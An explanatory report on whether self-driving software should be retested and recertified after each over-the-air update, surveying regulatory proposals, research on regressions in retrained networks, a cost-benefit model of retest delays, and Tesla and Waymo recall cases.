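# Retesting self-driving software after updates: proposals for the continuous certification of automated vehicles

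## What is a self-driving software update, and why does it reopen the question of safety?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, without human supervision. Driverless taxis use such systems. Developers rewrite and retrain the driving software many times a year and send the new versions to vehicles that already carry passengers. Vehicle certification, the legal process a new design must pass before it can be sold, was developed for parts such as brakes, lamps and seat belts, which change little after testing. Continuous certification refers to proposals to make permission to operate depend on evidence renewed throughout the vehicle's life. The strictest would require the developer to repeat its safety testing after every change. Others would rely on audits of the developer and data from the road.

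In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require manufacturers to have audited safety management covering the system's whole life, and to keep monitoring and reporting performance after the vehicles enter service.

### What the software does

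Driving software repeats a cycle many times a second. It perceives its surroundings by turning raw measurements from cameras, radar and laser sensors into a picture of the road and other road users. It predicts where each road user will be over the next few seconds, plans a path and a speed, and controls the steering, brakes and motor to follow that plan. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the European Commission's rules for approving driverless vehicles, lists much the same tasks, adds signalling and sounding the horn, and leaves out the choice of destination. It separates functions that take milliseconds, such as braking for an emerging hazard, from those that take seconds, such as choosing a lane.

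Driver assistance can look like automated driving to a passenger because the system steers, brakes or accelerates, but a human driver supervises and stays responsible. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind most legal definitions, sets out six levels: none (0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full automation (5). Only Levels 3 to 5 count as an automated driving system (ADS). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* explains that at Level 2 the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time; from Level 3 upwards the system performs the entire driving task while it is on, though a Level 3 system may still prompt a person to take over.

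Automation levels apply to individual features, and one car may have features at different levels. A software update can therefore give a car a higher level than it had when it left the factory. Tesla moved in this direction early, gradually extending its supervised Autopilot through wireless updates, as *Design Criteria to Architect Continuous Experimentation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Giaimo and Berger, 2017) describes. If an update introduces a fault in driver assistance, an attentive driver has some chance of catching it, but nobody can do so when the driver's seat is empty.

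### Operating conditions and releases

Engineers design every automated driving system for a set of operating conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the roads, areas, speeds and weather it can handle. A taxi service might cover the mapped streets of one city, up to 45 miles per hour, in anything but snow. No list of these conditions is ever complete. In *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) give the example of a cyclist or pedestrian on a motorway, which is illegal but still happens. Even before anyone changes the software, testing can cover only a sample of what the vehicle will meet.

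A release is one version of the driving software as installed in vehicles, and an over-the-air update is a new release sent to them by wireless connection. The software does not learn between updates. According to a summary of a UN working document by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rule-making, regulated safety systems are not trained in the field. Retraining produces a new version, which needs fresh validation and assessment and a controlled roll-out under the UN regulation on software updates. The UN group on artificial intelligence is still drafting its reference document and plans to submit it in June 2027. *AdaptAV* (2026) describes an alternative that researchers have tried, in which a larger model in the cloud keeps retraining a car's small on-board vision model from the live camera stream. With such a design, it would be hard to identify which version of the software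 had passed the test.

Privately owned cars add a further complication because their owners may skip updates. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from General Motors, modelled only two driver-assistance functions. Two updates to one and three to the other gave eleven possible combinations besides the original, and the researchers had seven vehicle models to run them on. A taxi operator that owns its fleet can limit the number of versions in use.

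### Kinds of change

Marko and colleagues give four reasons to update a car already in use: to meet new requirements such as a changed traffic rule, to fix errors and security holes, to improve performance, and to improve comfort. What the developer changes matters more for safety than the reason for the update.

A bug fix may change only a few lines of code. An engineer can read the changed lines and trace which functions depend on them, although Marko and colleagues warn that a fix can have side effects on functions the developer has already proven. A map update may not change any code, but if it places a stop line two metres too far forward, the car can stop in the path of crossing traffic.

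Retraining a neural network changes its behaviour by adjusting a very large set of numerical weights together until the outputs fit the training examples. No single weight corresponds to a task such as recognising a pram, so an engineer can learn almost nothing by comparing the old and new weights. Retraining is also the normal way to repair such a network. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), at the technology company Fujitsu, note in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* that retraining requires suitable data and does not always fix the defect.

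A new feature, such as making U-turns, has no record on the road. Expanding the operating area can also weaken the evidence of safety, even if the software stays the same, because the developer collected that evidence on other streets. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls for a decision on whether a change creates unreasonable risk each time Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, introduces new software, expands the operating domain or removes the trained operator.

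*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots in general, has a longer list that includes replaced sensors, updated third-party components and newly discovered hazards. It recommends analysing the impact of each safety-relevant change, running targeted tests for small ones and evaluating the system again when core behaviour changes. This is sensible, but someone has to decide which changes are small, and the number of altered lines of code is a poor guide.

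### Type approval and self-certification

Governments have two main ways of allowing a car design onto the market. Europe uses type approval, in which an authority approves a design before any vehicle of that design is sold. For a driverless vehicle, the manufacturer files a description of the operating conditions, sensors, maps, software architecture and validation methods, and the authority or its technical service assesses the system against the specifications. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles comply with federal standards. The government checks afterwards and can force a recall if it finds a defect.

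The two methods differ in who judges a car and when, but both rely on cars staying the same after they are judged. A brake test on one car is evidence about the hundred-thousandth because both have the same brakes. If the manufacturer later improves the brakes, the new ones go into cars not yet built, which can have their own test or declaration. Marko and colleagues observe that the development of conventional vehicles was nearly finished after production, whereas automated vehicles need improvement throughout their lives. An over-the-air update changes cars that have already passed, perhaps thousands in one night.

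Under European law, vehicles belong to one type if they do not differ in essential aspects such as the "system characteristics and design" of the ADS. This definition does not settle whether a car with a retrained network is still the same design. The European Commission also provides for a software identification number, which the manufacturer assigns to the software relevant to the approval. An inspector can use this number to check whether a car runs the approved version, but not to judge whether the next version is as safe.

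### The vocabulary of evidence

Verification means checking software against its written requirements, such as a requirement to detect a standing adult at 60 metres in daylight. Validation means gathering evidence that the system is safe enough in the conditions where it will be used, including situations that no written requirement covers. A system can pass verification but fail validation because its requirements were incomplete.

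A regression is something the old release did correctly and the new one gets wrong. Nakagawa and colleagues distinguish a developer's promise that overall accuracy will not fall from a promise that no individual case will go from right to wrong. The two are easy to confuse, but the second is far harder to keep.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the American law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a "structured, evidence-based argument" that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. It consists of claims, arguments and supporting evidence, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) allows for more than 150 sub-cases. A safety management system is the organisation, procedures and records by which a company finds and controls safety risks. An auditor of this system examines the company and may not ride in the car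 at all.

### A retrained pedestrian detector

Suppose a company runs 500 driverless taxis in one city on software release A. Its engineers notice that the cars recognise people with walking frames later than other pedestrians. They search the fleet's recordings, find 4,000 examples, pay people to mark the pedestrian in each and add the pictures to the training data. Somebody could already ask for evidence that the examples include rain and darkness, that the markings are right, and that the engineers kept the test pictures out of the training set, so that the test measures more than the software's memory of those pictures.

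The engineers retrain the detector and test it on 10,000 pictures of pedestrians. The new detector misses 200 people, a clear improvement on the 300 the old one missed. It finds 180 people the old one missed, but it also misses 80 the old one found.

The figures are invented, but the pattern is common. Researchers call the 80 cases negative flips. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) compared an old image classifier with an updated one trained on additional categories. In one comparison on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the error rate on the original categories fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the images went from right to wrong. By subtraction, about 9.4% went from wrong to right. A single error can matter less in driving in one respect, because a car's cameras record the same pedestrian many times and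 the software can miss them in one frame but still detect them in others.

An assessor could therefore ask to see the 80 pictures as well as the average, to check whether they show distant figures on the far pavement or children stepping out between parked cars. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) illustrates the difference with two estimates of a truck's position, the more dangerous of which places the truck too far away. But an assessor who allowed no flips at all might block the repair. When Nakagawa and colleagues tried to prevent every individual regression in a network that classifies pictures of cars, on training and test data together, they could repair almost nothing, in some runs one image or none. Even an update that causes no flips on known pictures may cause them on new ones.

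Next the engineers connect the new detector to the rest of the software, where the planner still has settings that suited the old one. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, measured how much this mismatch can degrade driving. In a simulator, they retrained a driving system's perception model from a different random starting point and left the planner unchanged. The old and new perception models were almost equally accurate (0.593 and 0.586, where 1 is perfect), but the driving score fell from 98.58 to 34.91 out of 100. Retraining the planner raised the score to 99.12, and adding a small conversion layer between the two parts instead raised it to 98.51.

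This was an end-to-end system, in which perception passes the planner long strings of numbers with no fixed meaning. The test covered a single manoeuvre, a right turn without traffic lights followed by a merge into dense traffic. A detector that outputs labelled boxes should cause less trouble. Any developer would also notice a collapse on that scale. But a good score for the detector alone is not evidence of how the car will drive, so an assessor has reason to demand tests of the whole system.

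Those tests usually begin in simulation and go on to a closed track and public roads. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one such procedure. Before driverless service starts in a given domain, Waymo runs the candidate release through simulated conflicts, scores collisions and serious injuries, and compares some simulated results with track tests of the same software. The debate over retesting is largely about how much of this testing to repeat for each later release. In the study by Bombarda and colleagues, 224 simulated tests of driver assistance took about 59 hours. The original software passed them all. Each of the five updates caused some tests to fail, from 7 of the 91 relevant tests for the mildest update to 33 of 91 for the worst. The researchers deliberately made the updates harsh (one cut the available braking force to a tenth), so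 these figures don't measure how often real updates cause failures.

The company must then decide whether to release version B. Some claims in its safety case rested on the old detector's results, so someone has to find them all and replace the evidence. A regulator could ask to read the revised case, send an independent assessor, or forbid the update until it has given permission. Or it could do none of this and just audit the company every few years on how it makes such decisions.

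Finally, the company sends release B to 20 taxis and, a week later, to the other 480. The city, the regulator or an insurer might want to know which release each car is running, how often cars running release B brake hard or come too close to a pedestrian, what result would lead the company to halt the roll-out, and how fast it could return to release A.

Suppose release A had driven five million miles without a human at the wheel, and those miles were the main reason for believing the taxis safe. Release B has driven none when it goes onto public roads. Release A's miles are evidence that release B is safe only to the extent that the two behave alike, and the engineers changed the detector to make release B behave differently.

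## What would a rule to retest after every update require, and who has proposed one?

If each new release needed its own permission, someone would have to decide which changes require a new test, who runs it, what counts as a pass, and what happens if the release fails. Few advocates of testing self-driving cars have answered all four questions. Most ask for one test before the first deployment and do not mention later releases. Those who discuss updates usually want less than a full retest.

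### Repeating the whole validation

The strictest rule would require the developer to repeat its whole validation for every release, from simulation to supervised driving on public roads, before sending it to the fleet. Warnings against this rule are easier to find than proposals for it. The closest to an open call is Sam Abuelsamid's *Over-the-Air Updates Should Be Subject to Type Approval* (2019). Abuelsamid spent much of his engineering career on brake and stability controls, and his main example is a 2018 Tesla update that changed the Model 3's braking after a poor review in Consumer Reports, an American product-testing magazine. The magazine then measured better braking on dry roads, but nobody ran the full certification tests, so it was unclear whether the car still met the brake standard.

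Abuelsamid wants regulators to vet such updates and to change their approval procedures so that urgent safety and security fixes are not delayed. This would require considerably less than repeating every test. His example is also an easy one, because a brake standard already exists and gives a clear pass or fail.

A developer who reruns only part of the test suite after an update may miss effects elsewhere in the software, which is an engineering argument for rerunning all of it. Testers of ordinary software save time by rerunning only the tests closest to the change, on the assumption that its effects stay local. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of test methods for robot software, reports that this assumption does not hold for autonomous systems. But the review also judges it impractical to run the full suite each time, given the cost of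 simulators, hardware rigs and road tests.

Retesting takes a long time even for simple systems. The 59-hour simulation suite that Bombarda and colleagues used covers one software configuration of two driver-assistance functions. Running it on all eleven updated configurations would take 649 hours, or 27 days, on one computer. More computers would shorten the simulations but not the track and road tests. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), which concerns the processors in self-driving cars, lists recertification after over-the-air updates among the dominant costs of automotive safety engineering. After each update, engineers must validate the system again, look for regressions, regenerate the evidence, and requalify the compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions.

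Part of the evidence comes from driverless miles on public roads, which no developer could repeat in advance because a new release needs permission before it can drive them.

### A driving test for each release

A standard test, much shorter than the developer's own validation, would avoid most of this expense. *Self-driving cars could have to pass a driving test* (Saripalli, 2018) is the clearest early proposal that also covers updates. Srikanth Saripalli, an engineer who builds autonomous shuttles, wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, to require test results before allowing any self-driving car on the road. Testers would put human drivers and the driving software through the same scenarios many times, including roadworks, wrong-way drivers, and police officers whose directions contradict the traffic lights. Software that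 did at least as well as the humans would pass, and Saripalli would apply the same comparison to updates for cars already in use. He modelled the test on drug trials, which can show that a medicine works even if nobody fully understands how.

He does not specify how many trials would be enough or who would conduct them. A larger problem is that the pass mark can exclude software that drives badly, but it cannot detect a regression unless the rule also compares each release with the one before it. If release A crashes one-fifth as often as human drivers, release B could crash four times as often as release A and still crash less often than humans. A single overall score can also hide who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen argue that an acceptably safe vehicle must meet several criteria at once, including lower risk than human driving in comparable conditions, no shift of risk onto vulnerable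 people, and no negligent driving.

Other proposals of the time did not cover updates. In *Independent validation will help AVs meet higher safety standards* (2018), Matthew Colford suggested that regulators begin by independently validating the 100 most common scenarios, such as merging into motorway traffic, at first in simulation. In his view, a car presented as fully automated that failed these tests should not be on public roads. Colford was head of policy at Applied Intuition, which sells simulation software for self-driving cars, so his employer stood to gain from such a rule. He did not ask for the tests to be repeated, although simulated tests would be the cheapest kind to repeat.

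Missy Cummings, then an engineering professor at Duke University, complained in Duke Today (2018) that driverless cars' computer systems had undergone too little testing. She gave the example of stickers that could make a car misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The following year she published a chapter on adapting human licensing examinations to autonomous systems. In it she warned that vehicles could become less safe unless certification took software upgrades into account, according to *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems* (Kusnirakova and Buhnova, 2023).

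Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has criticised the same gap but leans towards a different remedy. In a presentation to San Francisco's county transportation authority, Koopman (2023) objected that states license computer drivers without testing their proficiency and that recalls happen only after problems on the road. He wanted manufacturers to owe the same duty of care as a human driver, so that ordinary negligence law would apply to crashes. Such liability would automatically cover every release, since it applies to a crash whichever version was driving, but only after someone has been hurt.

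The best-developed driving test comes from Henry Liu, who runs Mcity, the University of Michigan's mock town for testing automated vehicles. In October 2024 he called for a national driver's test. His examples, reported in Transport Topics' *Expert Proposes Driver's Test for Autonomous Vehicles*, were turning left across traffic without a green arrow, stopping at a stop sign, and yielding to a small pedestrian. Liu thought the test should be "small cake" for companies ready for large-scale deployment, but admitted that no test could prevent every crash.

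*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the assessment in full. It has two parts, and testers can carry it out without access to the car's code or other internal workings. The first part, the Driver Licensing Test, uses set scenarios. For the scenario in which another car cuts in, the researchers took 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and described each by the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds. They graded the possible combinations by how hard the tested car would have to brake, excluded those that were trivial or made a collision unavoidable, and sampled the riskiest of the rest most densely. The car faces each sampled case three times, and a single collision in any run fails the whole test.

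Autoware, an open-source driving system, passed 6 of the 14 scenarios in simulation. It collided in all 51 cases in which an oncoming car drifted into its lane. The 14 scenarios correspond to 71.5% of the crash types seen in urban driving. Liu and colleagues chose them to demonstrate the method and plan to add more. The scenarios a test should include depend on the vehicle's operating conditions. Mcity (2020), describing a 50-scenario predecessor of this test, noted that a shuttle on a fixed route without roundabouts may not need a roundabout test. By the same logic, a company that extended the route would need to return to be tested on the scenarios it had skipped.

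The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate. The car drives laps of a simulated Mcity in traffic modelled on human drivers. Crashes in realistic traffic are too rare to count efficiently, so the simulator makes dangerous manoeuvres by other cars far more common than in real life. It corrects for this by multiplying each crash by a weight w = P/q, where P is the probability of that sequence of traffic in real life and q is its probability in the simulator. If a driver runs a red light once in 10,000 approaches in real life but once in 10 in the simulator, a resulting crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash. After about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of computing, Autoware's estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, compared with about 3 per million miles for human drivers in Michigan.

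This version has a serious gap as a test of updates, because Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception and gave the planner the true position of every object. The retrained pedestrian detector in release B would therefore not have affected the score, however many people it missed. They suggest adding simulated sensor data, which would close part of the gap. They bypassed perception again when they ran the crash-rate test on a real car with Autoware at the Mcity track. A car relied on its own sensors only in the licensing test at Mcity, where a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the company's driver-assistance software passed all ten cases, drawn from two scenarios.

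Liu has asked for a test before deployment, not one for every release. In *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Hill, he and Greg McGuire, Mcity's managing director, proposed that manufacturers pass the tests and then self-certify, with either industry or third parties running the tests. They compared this with the test that every new human driver must take, and did not mention updates. But a human driver is still the same person a year after passing, whereas an update can replace the part of the software that allowed the car to pass. Retesting already happens informally when a system fails. After Liu's team reported a fault that made the car freeze in a roundabout, the Autoware developers fixed it, and only another run could show that the fix had worked and broken nothing else.

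### New approval above a threshold

A lighter rule would require new approval only for large changes. Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*, found such a rule in Pennsylvania, where approval lasts indefinitely unless a material change occurs, and a developer must apply again to expand the operating conditions. It is harder to tell whether a retrained network is a material change than whether adding a new city is an expansion.

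*Continuous Homologation for Software-defined Vehicles*, from the German testing and certification company TÜV Rheinland, proposes a procedure for sorting updates. Homologation is the industry's word for official approval. For each proposed change, the manufacturer identifies the regulations that apply, traces which other components the change could affect, and adjusts the design until it settles on a route to approval. If the change affects only software whose failure poses little safety risk, the manufacturer follows a simple route, with a check at the start and a confirmation before release. If it affects any component with an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, a grade from A to D for the danger a failure would create, specialists in software, hardware and approval work through the design, tests and documents together. The manufacturer shares the results with the authorities and releases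 the update once it is approved.

The white paper's examples are a light-and-sound sequence that welcomes passengers, the warning noise of a quiet electric car, and an airbag that responds to a baby seat, none of which controls how the car drives. In an automated driving system, perception, prediction and planning all affect safety, so almost every meaningful release would meet the threshold and take the complex route. The rule would then come close to requiring the full repeat it was meant to avoid. The white paper also mentions approval by similarity, in which a manufacturer shows that a new component performs much like an approved one and skips extensive testing. Similar average accuracy would be weak grounds for approving a neural network this way, because it can hide negative flips.

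The people who drew up the scheme have a commercial interest in it. They work for TÜV Rheinland, the parts supplier Bosch and its software company ETAS, the IT firm T-Systems, Certivity and a German university. The paper recommends regulatory databases and names Certivity's as an example. A certifier gains if approvals recur throughout a car's life, and suppliers gain if fewer of those approvals are expensive. The paper also sets manufacturers the strategic aim of moving more functions into the low-risk category so that more updates qualify for the simple route. Separating the entertainment screen from the brakes is sound engineering, but the incentive to qualify for the simple route could also lead a company to classify a doubtful component as low-risk.

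Existing standards give little help in setting the threshold. Kusnirakova and Buhnova reviewed 14 of them and found that seven cover updates to a certified system, but that none of those seven requires an authority to repeat the whole certification. Typically the developer documents the change, tests thoroughly and monitors the vehicles on the road. The other seven do not cover updates, so a company that taught its cars to recognise a new traffic sign could not tell from them whether its certificate was still valid.

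### Permission that widens or narrows

In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose certifying specific combinations of use and context. A taxi might be allowed to carry passengers on dry suburban streets but not in the city centre at night. Regulators and designers would revise the list of approved combinations as they learned more, instead of relying on a test fixed in advance.

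Testing has three stages. In the laboratory, engineers check the software and build a mathematical model of how it should behave. They then put the system into difficult real or realistic situations under close control to find out where it fails. Finally, they release it for the permitted pairs and monitor whether it is reliable and does what its users expect. At any stage, they can return the system to an earlier one based on what they find.

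Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its radio connection, and might land on a delivery robot. They first assume that the chance of losing the connection equals the chance of regaining it. On that assumption, their model gives a chance of at least about 93% that the drone delivers the parcel without an incident. If trials show that the two chances differ, the engineers recalculate. They might then permit flights only where the chance of losing the connection is 15% or less, a condition the suburbs could meet but a city might not. To fly in the city too, the company could fit a better radio, arrange for more signal towers, or have the drone land on rooftops.

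For a self-driving taxi, this would make failure less drastic, because a release that did worse in rain could lose its permission to drive in rain and keep its other permissions. But Bakirtzis and colleagues do not name the body that would decide, or require a particular test for each new release. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a process that "terminates yet starts again", mainly because the environment changes. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare the process with how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, first approves a drug for limited uses and later for broader ones. The comparison fits a move to a new city but not a new release, because the drug's molecule stays the same while its permitted uses grow.

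In 2019, Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, proposed a simpler version called gated certification, set out in Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road*. A developer would apply for a licence limited to certain areas, speeds and weather. A panel of experts, paid from licensing fees, would review the simulations and test scenarios and decide whether planned road tests could go ahead. Levine intended the scheme to last until mandatory performance standards existed, and he did not mention updates.

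Kusnirakova and Buhnova want the certificate to lose value over time. It would have a position on a scale instead of being either valid or invalid, and that position might reflect the number of updates installed or the time since the last official check. Other vehicles could report suspicious behaviour, and a car with a falling reputation could lose its certificate temporarily or for good. Kusnirakova and Buhnova leave the meaning of the scale to further research. A plain count of updates would be a poor choice, since it would treat a corrected street name and a new pedestrian detector alike. The reports would also need safeguards, because a hacked or badly calibrated car could wrongly report a safe one.

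The proposals differ most in what an update would set in motion:

| Proposal | Who judges | If the system fails | Repeat after an update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuelsamid | Regulators | The update lacks approval | Yes, without slowing urgent fixes |
| Saripalli | NHTSA, from test results | No certificate | Yes |
| Colford | Independent validators | The car stays off public roads | Not mentioned |
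| Liu and colleagues | A third party | The developer repairs the system | Not requested |
| Levine, in Axios | A panel of experts | Planned road tests do not go ahead | Not mentioned |
| TÜV Rheinland | The manufacturer, then the authorities | The update does not go out | Only in full if safety components are affected |
| Bakirtzis and colleagues | Designers and regulators | Permission narrows or the design changes | Continual testing, no set trigger |
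| Kusnirakova and Buhnova | Undecided, partly other vehicles | The certificate loses value or lapses | Continual rechecking |

### The arguments over retesting

The case for a compulsory retest is that a bad update endangers pedestrians who have not agreed to the risk. The developer decides when to release the update and has the best information about it, but loses money while the release waits. Koopman (2023), in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told a US House committee that companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety and that regulation places no meaningful limits on them. An outside test would give a company's safety engineers a firm reason to hold back a release.

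Opponents object first to the cost. *Comments for the Record*, from the American Action Forum, a policy institute, cites the FDA, where approving a medical device can cost $31 million to $94 million. The Niskanen Center (2016), another policy institute, called approval before sale a potentially serious roadblock to a life-saving technology, and doubted that NHTSA has the power to regulate updates before they go out. The FDA figures cover complete approvals of new products, so they are a poor guide to the price of repeating a standard driving test. Liu's simulated laps took 936 hours on rented servers, which is cheap by comparison. Building and maintaining a simulator good enough to judge a commercial system would cost far more, but companies could spread that expense across many releases.

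Developers might also tune their software to a known test. A car could learn to handle 14 scenarios perfectly without driving much better on real streets. Liu and colleagues guard against this in the second part of their assessment by varying the surrounding traffic on every lap. The scenarios in their licensing test are fixed, which makes it easier to tune for, so an examiner would need to draw new ones each time. Frequent retesting would also let a company keep submitting releases until one passes. If a poor release has a 20% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 67%. Under a workable rule, the examiner would have to record every attempt and take earlier failures into account.

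The objection about delay is the most serious, because delay can injure people. Vertical's *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* describes the problem in aviation, where certification often takes years and millions of dollars, while some carmakers update their software every couple of weeks. It argues that autonomous software, once fixed, will not make the same mistake twice, and that the public benefits only if someone can certify the fix quickly. The first claim is too strong for retrained networks, which can regress. Still, it would be hard to defend a rule that left a known fault in thousands of cars while the fix waited for certification.

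### When waiting costs more than it saves

A simple inequality shows when a retest is worth the delay:

p·d·c·L > (1 − p)·b·T

The left side is the harm the test prevents, where p is the chance that an update is harmful, d the share of harmful updates the test catches, c the harm a harmful update does each week, and L the number of weeks before someone would have discovered it without the test. The right side is the benefit lost by waiting, where b is the weekly benefit of a good update and T the delay in weeks.

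Take a large fleet and measure harm in injuries. One update repairs a fault that injures two people a week. Another teaches the cars to make U-turns, which saves passengers some time and prevents one injury in fifty weeks by shortening journeys. All the numbers are invented:

| | Urgent fix | New feature |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the update is harmful (p) | 5% | 10% |
| Share of harmful updates caught (d) | 60% | 60% |
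| Injuries a week from a harmful update (c) | 2 | 2 |
| Weeks until discovery (L) | 4 | 4 |
| Injuries a week a good update prevents (b) | 2 | 0.02 |
| Delay in weeks (T) | 2 | 2 |
| Injuries the test prevents | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Injuries the delay causes | 3.8 | 0.036 |

Delaying the urgent fix causes about sixteen times as many injuries as the test prevents, while testing the new feature prevents about thirteen times as many as the delay causes. A single rule with a two-week wait would therefore be right for the new feature but badly wrong for the urgent fix.

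A faster test can make retesting worthwhile. Retesting breaks even at a delay of about 21 hours for the urgent fix and nearly 27 weeks for the U-turn feature. A simulation suite that takes 59 hours on one computer would therefore be too slow for the fix, but spreading it over three computers would cut the time to about 20 hours, just within the limit. If an update changes only the pedestrian detector and the test bypasses perception, d is zero and even a short delay isn't worthwhile.

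The company could also reduce the danger while it waits. Wansley, in *Regulating Driving Automation Safety*, proposes that regulators use recalls to make developers restrict where an unsafe system operates until they have safer code. Suppose the fault appears only at certain junctions, and avoiding them prevents 95% of the injuries. The fix then prevents 0.1 injuries a week instead of 2, the two-week delay leads to 0.19 injuries, and the retest becomes worthwhile. The inequality leaves out the detours and lost service passengers would face, the fee for the test, and the further delay when a good update fails by mistake.

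Doubling the fleet doubles both b and c. If engineers notice a fault only after a certain number of crashes, they will notice it in half the time, so L halves. The test then prevents the same amount of harm, but the harm from a given delay doubles, so a wait that is acceptable for a small operator may be too long for a large one.

A regulator who used this calculation would need to stop companies from labelling everything urgent. A developer that put the U-turn feature and the repair into one release could claim the fast route for both, so the rule would have to make the developer ship the repair alone. The regulator would also need a believable value for p, and the best source is the record of what past updates have done.

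## Have updates made self-driving cars less safe?

Some updates have made self-driving cars less safe. Tesla and Waymo have both reported updates to NHTSA that introduced faults the previous release did not have. Their recall filings also describe repairs that did not stop the problem, and faults that probably date from the system's early releases. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, which for software is usually another over-the-air update. The companies write these filings themselves, so the chronologies are detailed but give only the company's account.

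| Case | Origin of the fault | How it came to light | Vehicles | First known event to fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla false braking, 2021 | An update | Owners' complaints | 11,704 | About a day | Tesla could not reproduce the fault |
| Tesla rolling stops, 2020–22 | An update, on purpose | Talks with NHTSA | About 54,000 | 15 months, to the recall decision | Tesla switched the feature off |
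| Waymo school buses, 2025 | An update | Waymo's monitoring, bystanders, bus cameras | 3,067 | 8 weeks | Violations continued |
| Waymo gates and chains, 2022–24 | No single update | Collisions | 1,212 | 2 years | Waymo reported a much lower likelihood |
| Waymo flooded roads, 2026 | No single update | One empty car's encounter with a flood | 3,791 | Same day, by restricting operation | Permanent fix still to come in May 2026 |
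| Waymo motorway roadworks, 2026 | No single update | Repeated incidents | 3,871 | 11 weeks | First measures failed; new software in June |

### Updates that introduced a fault

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes a faulty release that the company sent late on Saturday 23 October 2021 to drivers testing version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta, which is a driver-assistance system despite its name. On Sunday morning, owners began to report false collision warnings and unnecessary automatic braking. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it restored an older version or switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. By evening, its engineers had reproduced the fault and written a correction, which they tested overnight and began sending out on Monday morning. When Tesla filed the recall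 that Friday, all but 17 cars had the corrected software or a newer version, and the company knew of no crashes or injuries.

The fault began in the car's computer, where two chips could lose contact with each other when the car woke from a parked mode in which one of them sleeps. The neural networks that process video then ran irregularly and could calculate negative speeds for nearby vehicles, which set off the brakes. A test drive that began with the car already awake would have missed this, as would a simulation that left out power management. The emergency response also carried a risk, because some cars had no automatic emergency braking for a day or so.

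An update can also make a car worse while working as its designers intended. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the feature, an earlier update, in October 2020, deliberately introduced the "rolling stop", in which the car passes a stop sign slowly without halting. A check against the written requirements would have found nothing wrong. Tesla decided to disable the feature in January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA.

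Waymo's school-bus fault is the best-documented regression in a driverless car. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's software had long included features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. A car waiting for a school bus could then wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on. The older features became dangerous only when engineers changed the predictions they relied on. Li and colleagues produced a similar mismatch in simulation.

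Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and in October its engineers analysed a rise in such events and traced the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send a fix without waiting for the next regular release. It reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November.

### The school buses after the repair

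The Austin school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who pass them illegally. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district checked the footage for Waymo cars only after a widely reported case in Atlanta, and its bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars passing illegally. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) also lists media reports as the prompt for the investigation the agency opened on 17 October.

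On 20 November the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that they had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) noted that five had happened after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a car drove past a bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The lawyers concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets during the hours when pupils travel. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused and said its fixes were sufficient.

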